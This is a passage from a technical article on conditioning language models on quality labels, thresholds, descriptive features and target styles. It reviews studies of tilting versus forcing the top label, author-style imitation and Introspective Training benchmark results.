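With these numbers, forcing is clearly better. Tilting is better only if "high" works badly for this prompt, for instance because the training data had few high-scoring examples of such prompts. Tilting would be better if the chance of a good answer under "high" fell from 0.8 to below about 0.36 and the other two chances stayed the same.

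How much the tilt differs from forcing depends on its strength and the number of levels. The weights 1, 2 and 4 correspond to κ of about 1.4. With κ = 10 and only three labels, the tilted probability of "high" would be 0.99, which is almost the same as forcing it. But if for another prompt the model gives "low" 90 per cent, "medium" nearly all the rest, and "high" one chance in 100,000, the same tilt selects "medium" about 93 per cent of the time and "high" about 1 per cent. The method's main attraction is that one setting favours the top level where the model gives it a realistic chance and a lower level where it doesn't.

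Lee and colleagues also tried a version without κ, in which the program draws 128 returns from the model's prediction and keeps the highest. It worked about as well. This resembles reranking but takes much less computation for text, since the program would draw 128 labels and generate only one answer.

### Asking for at least a given quality

Setting a minimum score also uses part of the model's prediction. In the invented example, a request for "at least medium" rules out "low" and keeps the other two labels in their predicted proportions, 0.3 to 0.2. The model would then write a medium answer 60 per cent of the time and a high one 40 per cent, and the chance of a good answer would be 0.62.

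Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained language models on requests of this kind, though they had another reason for it. A model trained with exact levels learns to imitate the text at each level. Under the top label it should therefore produce text of about the average quality of the top level, and nothing in the training favours the best examples within that level. They make this precise with a bound:

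|J − r̄| ≤ (r_max − r_min) × √(ε/2)

Here r̄ is the average score of the training examples with a given label, J is the expected score of the model's output under that label, and ε is the KL divergence between those examples and the model's output. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, the output's average score must be within 0.1 of the examples' average. This limit shrinks as the model imitates the examples more closely.

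In their method, one response serves as an example for every threshold it meets, so a response at the third of five levels becomes an example of "at least level 1", "at least level 2" and "at least level 3". They hoped the model would learn what separates each level from the next and apply this to new prompts. They acknowledge that earlier work on reinforcement learning had used "at least" requests. Their addition was to write the request in words, such as an instruction to produce a response "with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80", so that the model could use what it had already learned about the meaning of such instructions.

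They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks. For toxicity, they scored the worst of five responses to each prompt and averaged over prompts. For code, they measured how many programs passed the tests and how fast they ran compared with reference solutions, counting a failed program as 0.

| Training | Toxicity | Programs that passed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quarter of the data, no labels | 0.139 | 72.3% | 0.563 |
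| Exact level, as a special token | 0.134 | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Exact level, in words | 0.129 | 73.1% | 0.662 |
| Threshold, as a special token | 0.125 | 76.4% | 0.676 |
| Threshold, in words | 0.115 | 77.7% | 0.714 |

The third task was recommending music to Amazon customers from their earlier ratings. On a ranking measure where a perfect list scores 100, thresholds in words scored 1.15 and exact levels in words scored 0.74. Both scores are very low, but the methods ranked in the same order as in the other tasks.

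It's less clear that the thresholds themselves produced the gain. Li and colleagues kept only thresholds above the median score, which also removed the poorer responses from training because they met none of the remaining thresholds. Without this step, toxicity was 0.156 for thresholds written in words and 0.173 for thresholds given as tokens, both worse than for exact levels. A control that repeated the good responses equally often but left out the requests scored 0.132, so repetition alone doesn't explain the result. Thresholds most likely help in combination with filtering, which fits poorly with the argument that a model should learn from all the bad examples.

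The method also gives up the flexibility of a minimum. At inference, Li and colleagues always request the highest threshold, and the responses that exceed it are the ones in the top level, so in practice this is another way of forcing the top label, with a better-designed label. They concede that the bound also applies to a single threshold, and that any advantage must come from how the model generalises to new prompts. Quark and PPO, which keep generating and scoring new text during training, still achieved lower toxicity, at 0.107 and 0.102.

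In one test, they multiplied the highest training threshold by factors from 1.04 to 1.24, so the model received requests it had never seen. Results improved slightly at first and then declined. A request slightly beyond the training data seems to be harmless or even useful, but the model can't meet an arbitrarily high standard on request.

### Predicting features that the user can replace

The predicted label can also describe the text rather than grade it. Castillo and colleagues trained MANCELLE-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to predict descriptive features of the upcoming text. They obtained these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many parts, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable topic or trait. After discarding unclear features and merging similar ones, they had 844.

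During training, the model reads the true features of each segment before predicting its words. At inference, as it finishes a segment (about two sentences in a conversation), it scores all 844 features for the next one. The program gives a few of the highest-scoring features back to the model as "present" and a few of the lowest as "absent", and the model writes the next segment accordingly. To keep the model from relying on the earlier text alone, Castillo and colleagues cut the training text at 15 per cent of the boundaries between segments and attached a continuation from elsewhere, so that only the features indicated what would come next.

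Using predicted features unchanged brings no direct benefit. Castillo and colleagues show that such predictions contain no information beyond the text they are based on, so they can't lower the best achievable loss. The prediction is useful as a starting point that someone can change.

Users change it by blending the predicted features with features of their own. At strength 0 the model uses only its predictions, and at strength 6 only the user's features. A language model judged the answers from 0 to 2 on how strongly they expressed the requested concept, and on a quality score that combines fluency with following the instruction:

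| Strength | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

Blending the user's features equally with the model's prediction hardly steered the text, while replacing the prediction completely had a strong effect and lowered quality only slightly. This may be partly because the program passes on only the most extreme features of the blend, so the user's features have no effect unless they outrank the model's own. A gentler variant kept the model's predictions but blocked those that didn't suit the concept. At full strength it scored 0.95 on the concept and 1.21 on quality, so keeping the model's predictions gave much less control than replacing them, with almost no gain in quality.

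The fluency score alone was 0.97 at full strength. When the prompt asked for the concept, the more heavily trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 1.57 for fluency and 1.19 for the concept. MANCELLE's steering generally held up better than prompting when an attacker added text to undo it.

These results favour overwriting, but the features describe content rather than quality. The scores also miss some of the damage, because the judge's instruction score measures whether an answer stays on topic, not whether it is correct. When asked why Kobe beef is expensive with the features set fully to loans and mortgages, the model wrote about the beef's liquidity and credit risk as if it were a financial asset. With the same features at strength 1, it discussed cattle breeding and marbling.

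### When the prediction is too low

The predicted label reflects how text after similar prompts scored in training, which may be well below what the model could write. Suppose a prompt full of spelling mistakes leads the model to assign a probability of 90 per cent to "low", 9 per cent to "medium" and 1 per cent to "high", although it would answer well 80 per cent of the time under "high". Weighting the labels by 1, 2 and 4 changes this prediction only slightly, so the model would still write under "low" 80 per cent of the time, and the chance of a good answer would be about 0.27.

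There are reasons to expect such errors. The translation model graded its own finished translations unreliably, and a model that predicts a label before writing has less information to use. MANCELLE's predictions were also imperfect. Its average benchmark score rose from 0.317 to 0.349 when Castillo and colleagues supplied the true features of the correct text, though those features also reveal part of the answer.

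A model trained on recorded games can also underestimate the achievable score when no single recording is good throughout. Suppose one player starts well and finishes badly, while another starts badly and finishes well. Playing well throughout may be possible, but no recording shows it, so the model predicts a poor result after a good start. Combining the good parts of different recordings is called trajectory stitching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformers and covers later variants designed to reduce the problem.

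One reply is to train the model to predict optimistically. *Reinformer* (2024) does this with expectile regression, which penalises predictions that are too low more than those that are too high. A setting m between 0 and 1 controls the balance. At m = 0.5, the two errors count equally and the model predicts the average. As m approaches 1, the prediction approaches the highest return in the data for that situation, without exceeding it. If "low", "medium" and "high" count as 1, 2 and 3 and have the usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 1.7, and the prediction rises to 2.5 at m = 0.9 and about 2.94 at m = 0.99.

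*Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) corrects a trained model's return predictions without changing the model. It compares the predicted returns with those in the recordings and replaces the hand-set tilt with a distribution of expert returns estimated from the same data.

Both replies come from settings where many recordings pass through similar situations, so the data show what good play can achieve from those situations. But a text collection often has only one answer to a given prompt, so the model has to estimate the highest achievable score from similar prompts. If careless questions mostly received careless answers, even an optimistic prediction may stay low.

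## The case for matching the target style first

Asking for the highest score and starting from the predicted one both treat quality as a single scale on which more is better. This works poorly when someone wants text that a particular person, community or software project would have written. A ghostwriter who turns a politician's blunt speech into elegant prose has failed at the job, even if raters would prefer the new version. A programmer who adds a cleverer way of handling errors to a project that consistently uses another makes the code harder to maintain. In tasks like these, departing from the target is an error, so the model should match the target first and improve on it only in ways that preserve the match.

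With labels, matching the style first means giving the model a style s before a quality label q. An author's name, a web address or a few sample passages might specify the style, and the model then samples from p(y | x, s). Adding q narrows this to p(y | x, s, q), which helps only if high-scoring text in that style still reads like it. Some developers follow this order of priorities when they train and judge models that imitate, though mostly without stating it.

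### One scale for many readers

A quality score usually combines many people's judgements, either by averaging them or by training a reward model on all of them. Suppose half of a magazine's readers rate plain prose 9 out of 10 and ornate prose 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both styles average 6, so a compromise that everyone rates 7 gets the top label, even though it is nobody's first choice. Always setting the label to that value then gives every reader the compromise. If the label also recorded whose score it was, the model could give each reader prose they would rate 9.

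Hiring raters with better taste leads to a different compromise, but still a compromise, because good editors disagree too. Choosing from more candidates makes the problem worse. When a developer picks the better of two random texts, the score mostly filters out writing that nobody would like. Among thousands of texts, the top candidates are all competent, and the differences between them are largely a matter of taste.

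This argument applies only to the upper end of the scale, which the top label represents. Almost everyone dislikes garbled sentences and contradictions, so a pooled score can remove these without favouring one taste over another.

### How to measure a style match

Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. The usual tool is a model that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts by one author get similar lists. In *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on a million Reddit users, each with at least 100 comments. They used it to steer a language model towards the style of a writing sample of a few hundred words, then scored the results with two other embedding models. One of these was trained to be less sensitive to topic, since texts by one author can otherwise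 get similar embeddings because they cover the same subjects.

General-purpose embeddings barely distinguish between authors. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) tested several on pairs of 1,500-word passages. One gave an average similarity of 0.81 to pairs by the same author and 0.79 to pairs by different authors. They then had a language model rewrite between 10 and 80 per cent of the sentences in a passage, and trained the embedding model to give lower similarity scores when more sentences had changed. The training also included pairs by different authors, with a target score of zero. Afterwards, the average similarity was 0.66 for pairs by the same author and 0.35 for pairs by different authors.

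Fluency also needs a different standard when the aim is imitation. Human writers often choose words to which a language model assigns low probability, and such choices may be part of an author's style. A very low perplexity can therefore mean that the output has lost the author's style. Khan and colleagues compared the fluency of the output with that of the target author's own writing and counted a smaller gap as better, so an imitation of someone who writes in fragments should also contain fragments.

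Human readers can test style matching more directly. They see two imitations next to a passage by the real author, without knowing who or what wrote the imitations, and choose the one closer in style. To judge quality separately, they see the same two imitations without the original and choose the better written one. This method suits famous authors with distinctive voices. Khan and colleagues relied on automatic scores because people find it hard to tell ordinary writers apart.

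Both methods look at one text or a small sample at a time, so a model could do well by writing the same convincing page again and again. Comparing whole collections catches this. The simplest way is to count how often each token occurs in the generated text and in the real text, and to measure the distance between the two sets of frequencies. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings instead:

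MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are texts from the real collection, y and y′ are generated texts, and k measures how similar two embeddings are. If the two collections have the same mix of texts, the terms cancel and the distance is zero. If the generated texts are a thousand copies of one page, they resemble each other far more than they resemble the varied originals, so the second term outweighs the third and the distance grows.

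### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used blind comparisons to judge style and quality separately. They asked 28 trained writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, did the same. Writers and models received the same prompts, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage to recreate in 200 to 450 words.

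For 30 living authors, Chakrabarty and Dhillon also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete books. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model describe the content of each one, and trained GPT-4o to write the excerpt from the description. They left out the passages that the test asked for. Three of the trained writers and five lay readers then judged each pair of human and AI texts, and the majority decided. The AI text won this often:

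| Judges and question | AI with prompting | AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers, writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Lay readers, closeness to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The experts preferred the human text on quality in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the models were only prompted, and fine-tuning reversed that preference. The change of models doesn't explain the reversal, because GPT-4o was the only model fine-tuned, and with prompting alone experts preferred its text in just 12 per cent of quality comparisons.

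The results under prompting support the argument against a single quality scale. On the same texts, experts strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers slightly preferred the AI writing. Lay readers also agreed less with one another about quality, scoring between 0.07 and 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for experts. Some of the lay disagreement may come from carelessness rather than taste, but the written comments show real conflicts between style and ease of reading. One lay judge asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long" in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. Quality scores from that judge would push a model away from the style it is meant to match.

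The AI's share rose on both quality and style, but it rose more on style. Among experts, it rose by 44.9 percentage points on quality and 53.1 on style. Among lay readers, it rose by 12.9 and 32.7. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) repeated the comparison with 516 general readers and broke the results down by author. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share on style for 29 of the 30 authors, with a median gain of 34.2 points. It raised the share on quality for 24 authors, with a median gain of 13.4 points and a worst result of a 14.1-point fall. Most of these judgements came from general readers, who already liked the quality of the prompted text, which left less room for improvement.

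Imitations of the American writer Tony Tulathimutte can rate well for quality but poorly for style match. In the University of Michigan interview *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says the fine-tuned model still struggled with Tulathimutte's style, although it could write fluent prose that some lay readers might rate highly. Dhillon suggests two reasons: Tulathimutte has published fewer books to train on, and his writing mixes internet slang with transgressive humour and sharp changes of tone. The second reason is more convincing, because Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relation across the 30 authors between the amount of training text and readers' preferences.

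It is less clear that matching the author caused the gain in quality. Prompted models write in a recognisable style, full of clichés and over-explained emotions, that the experts disliked. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted texts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Training on any well-written books might have removed the same habits. Testing a model fine-tuned on one author and asked to imitate another would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

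The choice of targets also favoured the fine-tuned models, because all 50 authors are admired and a close imitation had a good chance of reading well. The fine-tuned results rest on only 30 short AI texts, one per author, each compared with three human texts. They are weak evidence about whole stories, where plot and structure matter more.

Matching a style this way takes a lot of text. Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting. Training and generating 100,000 words cost a modest median of 81 dollars per author, but few people have written several books to train on. For most targets a developer has only a small sample, the case Khan and colleagues studied. They found that GPT-3.5 imitated such samples less well than earlier models had. This fits the suspicion that training for general appeal gives a model a style that is hard to override, though the result is old and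 covers only one generation of models.

### Using authorship as a reward

A style score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained four 8-billion-parameter models this way with GRPO, one each for Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Thomas Hardy and Mark Twain. Each model wrote 16 stories for the same prompt, and each story earned

reward = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

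The style term measured how similar the story was to a passage by the target author, using the embedding model trained to tell authors apart. For content, another language model graded grammar, clarity, coherence and concision, and halved the grade if the story ignored the requested plot. Completeness depended on length and on whether the story ended with "THE END".

Liu and colleagues point out that evaluations often conflate style with overall writing quality. Their reward separates the two and gives style more weight. If the style score rises by 0.2 and the content score falls by 0.3, the total reward still rises by 0.03.

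The embedding model that best distinguished between authors was a poor source of rewards. In pilot runs, it rarely gave stories a reward above 0.2, so the generator got little information about which attempts were better. Liu and colleagues switched to a more lenient embedding model. Any strict measure of style could have the same problem, because a model that starts far from its target needs to be rewarded for getting slightly closer.

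The results use a rescaled similarity score, where 0 is the lower quartile for genuine passages by different authors and 1 is the upper quartile for genuine passages by the same author. The trained models scored 0.984 for Austen, 0.962 for Twain, 0.819 for Hardy and 0.807 for Dickens, an average of 0.893. GPT-oss-120B, the best of the larger models compared, averaged about 0.52 without this training.

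These scores need some scepticism, because the kind of judge that supplied the rewards also graded the results. The Austen score is so close to the upper quartile that the generated stories must have resembled Austen's passages more than most pairs of passages by one author resemble each other. The generator may have learned to score well with the judge rather than to write like Austen. Liu and colleagues kept *Pride and Prejudice* and Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* out of the judge's training data, so the judge had not simply memorised those books. But they acknowledge that shared vocabulary and subject matter may still affect its scores.

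They report no content scores for the four finished models, so we can't tell from the average of 0.893 how much matching the style lowered quality. In an earlier version of the work, with Twain as the only target, they said that content quality was competitive with larger models but that completeness remained a challenge. They also warn that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated patterns, such as similar openings. We could detect this repetition by comparing whole collections of stories, but not by scoring stories one at a time.

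### Matching a whole collection

Rosmine (2026), in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, tried to match a collection of web documents instead of one author. The method, Distribution Fine Tuning (DFT), is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat this single developer's experiment. The published measurements are still useful because they cover both style match and judged quality.

Rosmine starts from the premise that ordinary supervised fine-tuning works on individual examples, so the overall mix of outputs can still be wrong. After Qwen models were trained on 185,000 documents, their output depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, 53 per cent of texts had three sentences in a row that began with the same word, compared with 17 per cent of human texts. At 1.0 this fell to 16 per cent, but 36 per cent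 of the texts contained stray non-English characters. An AI judge preferred the texts generated at 0.7, but word frequencies were closest to those of human texts at 1.0, so the best temperature for judged quality was not the best for matching style.

DFT improved both measures at a single setting. For the 14-billion-parameter model, MMD fell from 0.037 to 0.018, and the share of comparisons it won against human text rose from about 25 to 40 per cent. The baseline figures are the best that ordinary fine-tuning reached under any setting, which makes the comparison stricter. But 8 per cent of the DFT model's texts contained non-English characters, compared with 0.1 per cent of human texts.

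Rosmine also ran the same tests on much larger commercial and open models:

| Model | Wins against human text, according to an AI judge | MMD from human text |
|---|---|---|
| DFT, 14 billion parameters | 36.5% | 0.018 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 0.11 |
| Claude 4.6 | 94% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 0.17 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 92% | 0.16 |

If a developer turned this judge's verdicts into quality labels, the top label would go mostly to text six to nine times as far from human writing as the DFT model's. Rosmine notes that both columns are biased, because AI judges tend to favour AI text and the larger models weren't trained on this collection. The figures therefore can't be used to rank the models by writing quality, but the judges' bias towards AI text is a reason for caution about forcing the top label when a model has supplied the scores.

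### When the target has faults

A model that imitates a text faithfully also copies its mistakes. In OpenAI's 2021 report on Codex, an early model for writing code, Codex wrote worse code after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a prompt with correct code, even when the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with model size, presumably because larger models were better at picking up the quality of the code in the prompt.

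Codex learned mainly by predicting existing code. Developers now commonly train coding models to pass tests too, which favours fixing a bug over continuing it, so the size of the gap in 2021 is a poor guide to current models. The risk remains for any training that rewards only resemblance. The author-imitation experiment barely tests this risk, because published books by prizewinning authors have already been edited. Forum posts or first drafts would be a harder test.

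One reply is to distinguish between habits the target writer would defend and faults the writer would want corrected. Khan and colleagues give the example of someone who writes in a dialect and wants suggestions in the same dialect, which might score lower on general fluency. That person presumably doesn't want wrong dates. Likewise, the maintainers of a software project want to keep their naming conventions but fix their security holes. Tests can check whether code works regardless of its style, so a developer can match the codebase and reject whatever fails. For prose, the developer has to decide which oddities to keep, and readers may disagree about them, as they did over Wallace's long sentences.

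## Does the highest label give the best output?

In translation, output quality rose with the label, so the top label was the obvious choice. In tests on mathematics and programming, the top label usually gives better output than no label, but a lower label often gives better output than the top one.

In the largest of these tests, Cui and colleagues tried a method called Introspective Training at almost every stage of training, on models with 7.5 and 12 billion parameters.

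### Grading and labelling the text

A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, graded each document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, density and accuracy of facts, and efficiency (wasting no words). It then wrote a critique of one or two sentences and gave an overall grade, which did not have to be the average of the other five. The overall grade became one of five labels: "low", "medium-low", "medium", "medium-high" or "high".

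The rubric rewards advanced material as well as good writing. One of the graded examples is a school worksheet about the sentence "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California". The judge found it accurate and gave it full marks for efficiency, but 2 for expertise and 3 overall, because the content was basic. So a text labeled "medium" can be clear and correct but cover an easy subject.

For a document d with label q, the loss in pretraining is

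loss = −log p(q) − Σ log p(dₜ | q, d₁, …, dₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of d

Because the label comes first, its term in the loss only teaches the model how common each quality level is. In supervised fine-tuning, the label goes into the instructions at the start of the conversation and is not included in the loss.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on one pass through a mixture of about 106 billion tokens. They labelled only a maths part and a code part, together about 22 per cent of the tokens. Compared with ordinary training on the same mixture, the average score over eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7. Scores rose from 35.8 to 50.2 on GSM8K (school maths problems) and from 42.2 to 53.9 on MATH (competition problems). They also rose by 4.9 points on HumanEval and 8.2 on MBPP, which test programming, but fell by 2 points on a test of science questions.

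The gains in fine-tuning were smaller. On three collections of examples, the averages rose from 36.5 to 37.7, from 49.2 to 50.0, and from 43.7 to 45.4. Cui and colleagues suggest that people had already selected this data heavily, so the labels had fewer differences in quality to capture. For the third collection, they also tried finer grading. The judge compared examples in pairs, a statistical model turned the results into a ranking, and the best 15 per cent got the top label. This raised the average to 46.1.

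They also continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens, using mathematics data for the first two benchmarks below and code for the other two:

| 12-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| After ordinary extra training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| After extra training with labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

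Only the HumanEval result is a clear success. On MBPP, the labelled model did worse than the ordinary one and worse than it had before the extra training. On mathematics, the extra training made the model worse with or without labels, though less so with them.

### Which label produced the scores

Cui and colleagues treated all five labels as candidates at inference, so these results don't show what happens when a user always forces the top label. They gave the ordinary models a similar choice, between the five labels and no label, so the comparison between the two kinds of training is reasonably fair. They don't state which label produced the average of 48.7.

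For some other models, they report the result under every label. The first four columns below come from a 7.5-billion-parameter model further trained on only mathematics or only code. The last column comes from the same starting model further trained on the mixed collection.

| Label at inference | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight benchmarks, mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
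| Ordinary training | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 | 46.8 |
| No label | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 | 46.8 |
| low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 46.6 |
| medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 | 50.4 |
| medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 | 53.1 |
| high | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 | 51.7 |

The highest label, "high", doesn't give the best score in any column. After training on the mixed collection, the headline result of 53.1 came from "medium-high". Forcing "high" would have given 51.7, which keeps 4.9 of the 6.3 points gained over ordinary training. On the two mathematics benchmarks, "high" was within 3 points of the best label. On both code benchmarks, it scored less than a point above ordinary training, losing almost all of the gain.

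Choosing the best label after seeing the results also tends to overstate its score. Suppose all five labels were equally good and each measured score had a random error of about 1 point. The highest of the five scores would then be about 1.2 points too high on average. Small differences in the table, such as 49.0 against 48.5 on MATH, are therefore weak evidence that one label is better. The gap of about 10 points between "medium-low" and "high" on MBPP is much harder to explain by chance.

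The choice matters more when there are more candidate prompts. Cui and colleagues also trained models with the judge's written critiques in place of labels, then tested them with 50 different critiques placed before the problems, from glowing ones to "Poor quality content." The best critique gave an average of 55.7 after training on the mixed collection. But the best of the same 50 critiques also raised an ordinary model, trained without critiques, from 46.8 to 49.6, so almost 3 points could be gained just by trying out prompts on the benchmark.

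A developer could check whether a lower label works better by trying all five on a separate set of problems with known answers, then using the one that scores best. Without such a set, forcing the top label was a reasonable guess for mathematics but a poor one for code.

### Why the top label was worse for code

The judge used the same rubric for programs as for prose, and Cui and colleagues concede that qualities such as educational value suit code badly. For example, one critique at grade 2 describes a strong implementation but criticizes it for being "a functional code snippet, not an educational document". Short, working code could thus end up under "low" or "medium-low", even though it is what a programming benchmark requires. This would explain the oddest result in the table, where asking for low-quality code gave 58.5 on MBPP, 8 points more than asking for high-quality code.

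The top label was also rare, applying to only about 3.5 per cent of the code collection. Cui and colleagues describe those programs as more templated and narrower in style than the rest, and suspect that the judge rated code as good because it was conventional.

On MBPP, programs averaged 1,474 characters under "high" and 915 under "medium-low". Under "high", 11.7 per cent tried to load a missing library, compared with 4.1 per cent under "medium-low". Programs that ran but gave wrong answers were a little less common under "high", so the lower score under that label came from crashes rather than from worse reasoning. Some of the programs that crashed might have worked with the right libraries installed.

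Missing libraries don't explain the failures on HumanEval, where they were rare under "high". On that benchmark, 12.2 per cent of the programs generated under "high" crashed because they used an undefined name, compared with 3.1 per cent under "medium-low". This 9.1-point difference is about as large as the whole difference in the pass rate.

MBPP had a further problem. Its tests call a function by a fixed name, such as "find_Volume", but after training on the mixed collection, the model under "high" tended to use more descriptive names, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume". It got the name wrong in 58.3 per cent of its programs under "high", compared with 3.9 per cent without a label. The score was 21.8 under "high" and 49.6 without a label, though programs with the right name passed slightly more often under "high". When Cui and colleagues put the function's name and inputs into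 the prompt, the score under "high" rose to 59.4. They used this version of the test for their other MBPP results.

On the corrected test, however, all five labels scored between 59.4 and 61.5, with "low" tied for first place, against 52.1 without a label. Having a label helped, but its level hardly mattered. The level did matter on MATH, where "low" scored 36.3 and "high" scored 46.6. In this mixture only the mathematics and code had labels, so any label marked the text as coming from one of those two parts, much as a subject tag would. That cannot account for the whole gain, because a version with labels on every document, where having a label did not indicate the subject, reached the same overall average.

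An older chatbot experiment also found that the best setting was below the maximum. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot trained with a control for how often it asked questions, in eleven steps from never to always. More than 100 people chatted with each version and rated the conversation. They found the chatbot most engaging when 65.7 per cent of its replies contained a question, and thought it listened best at 48.9 per cent. A version that asked a question in nearly every reply was less engaging, though only 11.9 per cent of its raters said it asked too many. People in the training conversations asked questions in 28.8 per cent of their replies, so the best setting was also above the human average.

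This control set a trait rather than a level of quality, so there was little reason to expect the highest setting to give the best output. But a quality label also affects such traits, so the highest label may produce a long program with many libraries when three lines would be enough. Some traits are still best at an extreme. For example, See and colleagues got the best ratings by reducing repetition below the level in human conversations.

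### Quality scores in pretraining

Most studies of labels in pretraining test whether the labels help a model learn, and few test the effect of forcing the top score. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* tested this by putting "Quality Score: 5" in front of each question. A model trained with quality scores averaged 47.0 per cent over nine benchmarks with this label and 46.6 without it, while an ordinary model averaged 46.7. The gain of 0.4 points from adding the label is small, and results fell on three of the nine benchmarks. A topic label that matched the content helped slightly more, raising the average of a model trained with topics from 46.7 to 47.5. The experiment did not try quality scores of 3 or 4, so it can't show whether 5 was the best choice.

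The same model did worse than the ordinary model when the prompt had neither a label nor worked examples, averaging 45.8 against 46.7. Adding five worked examples closed nearly all of the gap. This agrees with the results on artificial grammars in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, where labelled training hurt most when the prompt was short.

Fan and colleagues' finer quality scores did help, but they left the label empty at test time, so the top score played no part in the result. They also put the same five meaningless tokens in front of the documents, and this alone raised the average from 46.7 to 47.1. The model gave one of these tokens much less weight when reading high-quality documents than when reading poorer ones, so it had evidently learned to tell them apart without any quality scores.

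An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests how quality scores might help, although they did not test such scores. They replaced each web address with a random string, so that documents from one site still shared a label but the label no longer meant anything. The average was 56.7, the same as with the real addresses, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training, so grouping similar documents was apparently enough to produce the gain. A quality score could speed up learning in the same way, without the model learning to write better text when given the top score.

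The gains that Cui and colleagues report are different because their labelled model outperformed the ordinary one, on average, only when given a label at inference. Theirs is also the only one of these studies that compares all the levels, so the case against always forcing the top label in pretrained models rests heavily on one set of experiments.

### Too few examples at the top

Suppose a collection has a million programs, 3.5 per cent of them with the top label. If 1 per cent of the programs solve a particular kind of problem, and these get the top label as often as the rest, the model sees only 350 top-labelled solutions of that kind. If the judge tends to mark such solutions down, the model may see only a few dozen. This low coverage wouldn't show up in an average over common problems.

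Cui and colleagues trained on three versions of the mathematics collection, containing the top level alone, the top two levels, or the top three. More levels gave better results, and the advantage grew as training went on. With the top level alone, the scores eventually started to fall, probably because the model had gone over the same few documents too often. This is a good reason to keep weaker examples, but it doesn't show that labels are better than filtering, because they didn't test filtered data without labels.

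Bayes' rule shows what goes wrong when coverage runs out completely. For a prompt x, an answer y and a label q,

p(y | x, q) = p(y | x) × p(q | x, y) / p(q | x)

If the top label never occurs with this kind of prompt, p(q | x) is zero, and so is p(q | x, y) for every answer that occurs in the data. The right-hand side becomes zero divided by zero. The training data then don't constrain what the model should write, so the output depends entirely on how it generalises from other prompts.

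*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) gives conditions that guarantee that asking for a score works in games and similar tasks. From every starting position, the recorded players must have reached the requested score with at least some minimum probability. Chance must play almost no part in what follows an action, and the target must go down by exactly the reward already earned. If chance plays any part, the guarantee gets weaker as the minimum probability gets smaller. The first condition is the hardest to meet for text, because every prompt is a new starting position and most prompts have no top-scoring answer on record.

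Models can still handle some requests that did not appear in training. The game-playing model in Seaquest responded to targets above its best recorded score, and language models still worked with thresholds slightly higher than any in their data. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable web address for each benchmark, such as "www.factquizmaster.com" for a test of general knowledge. They wrote each address without trial and error, and the addresses raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2. This probably worked because "fact" and "quiz" also occur in real addresses, so the model could use what it had learned from those. A quality score of 6 on a scale that ends at 5 gives the model no such hints, except that 6 is a larger number.

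One can also exaggerate a label that the model does know. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* did this by comparing the probability of each next token with and without the label:

weight = p(token | no label) × (p(token | label) / p(token | no label))^γ

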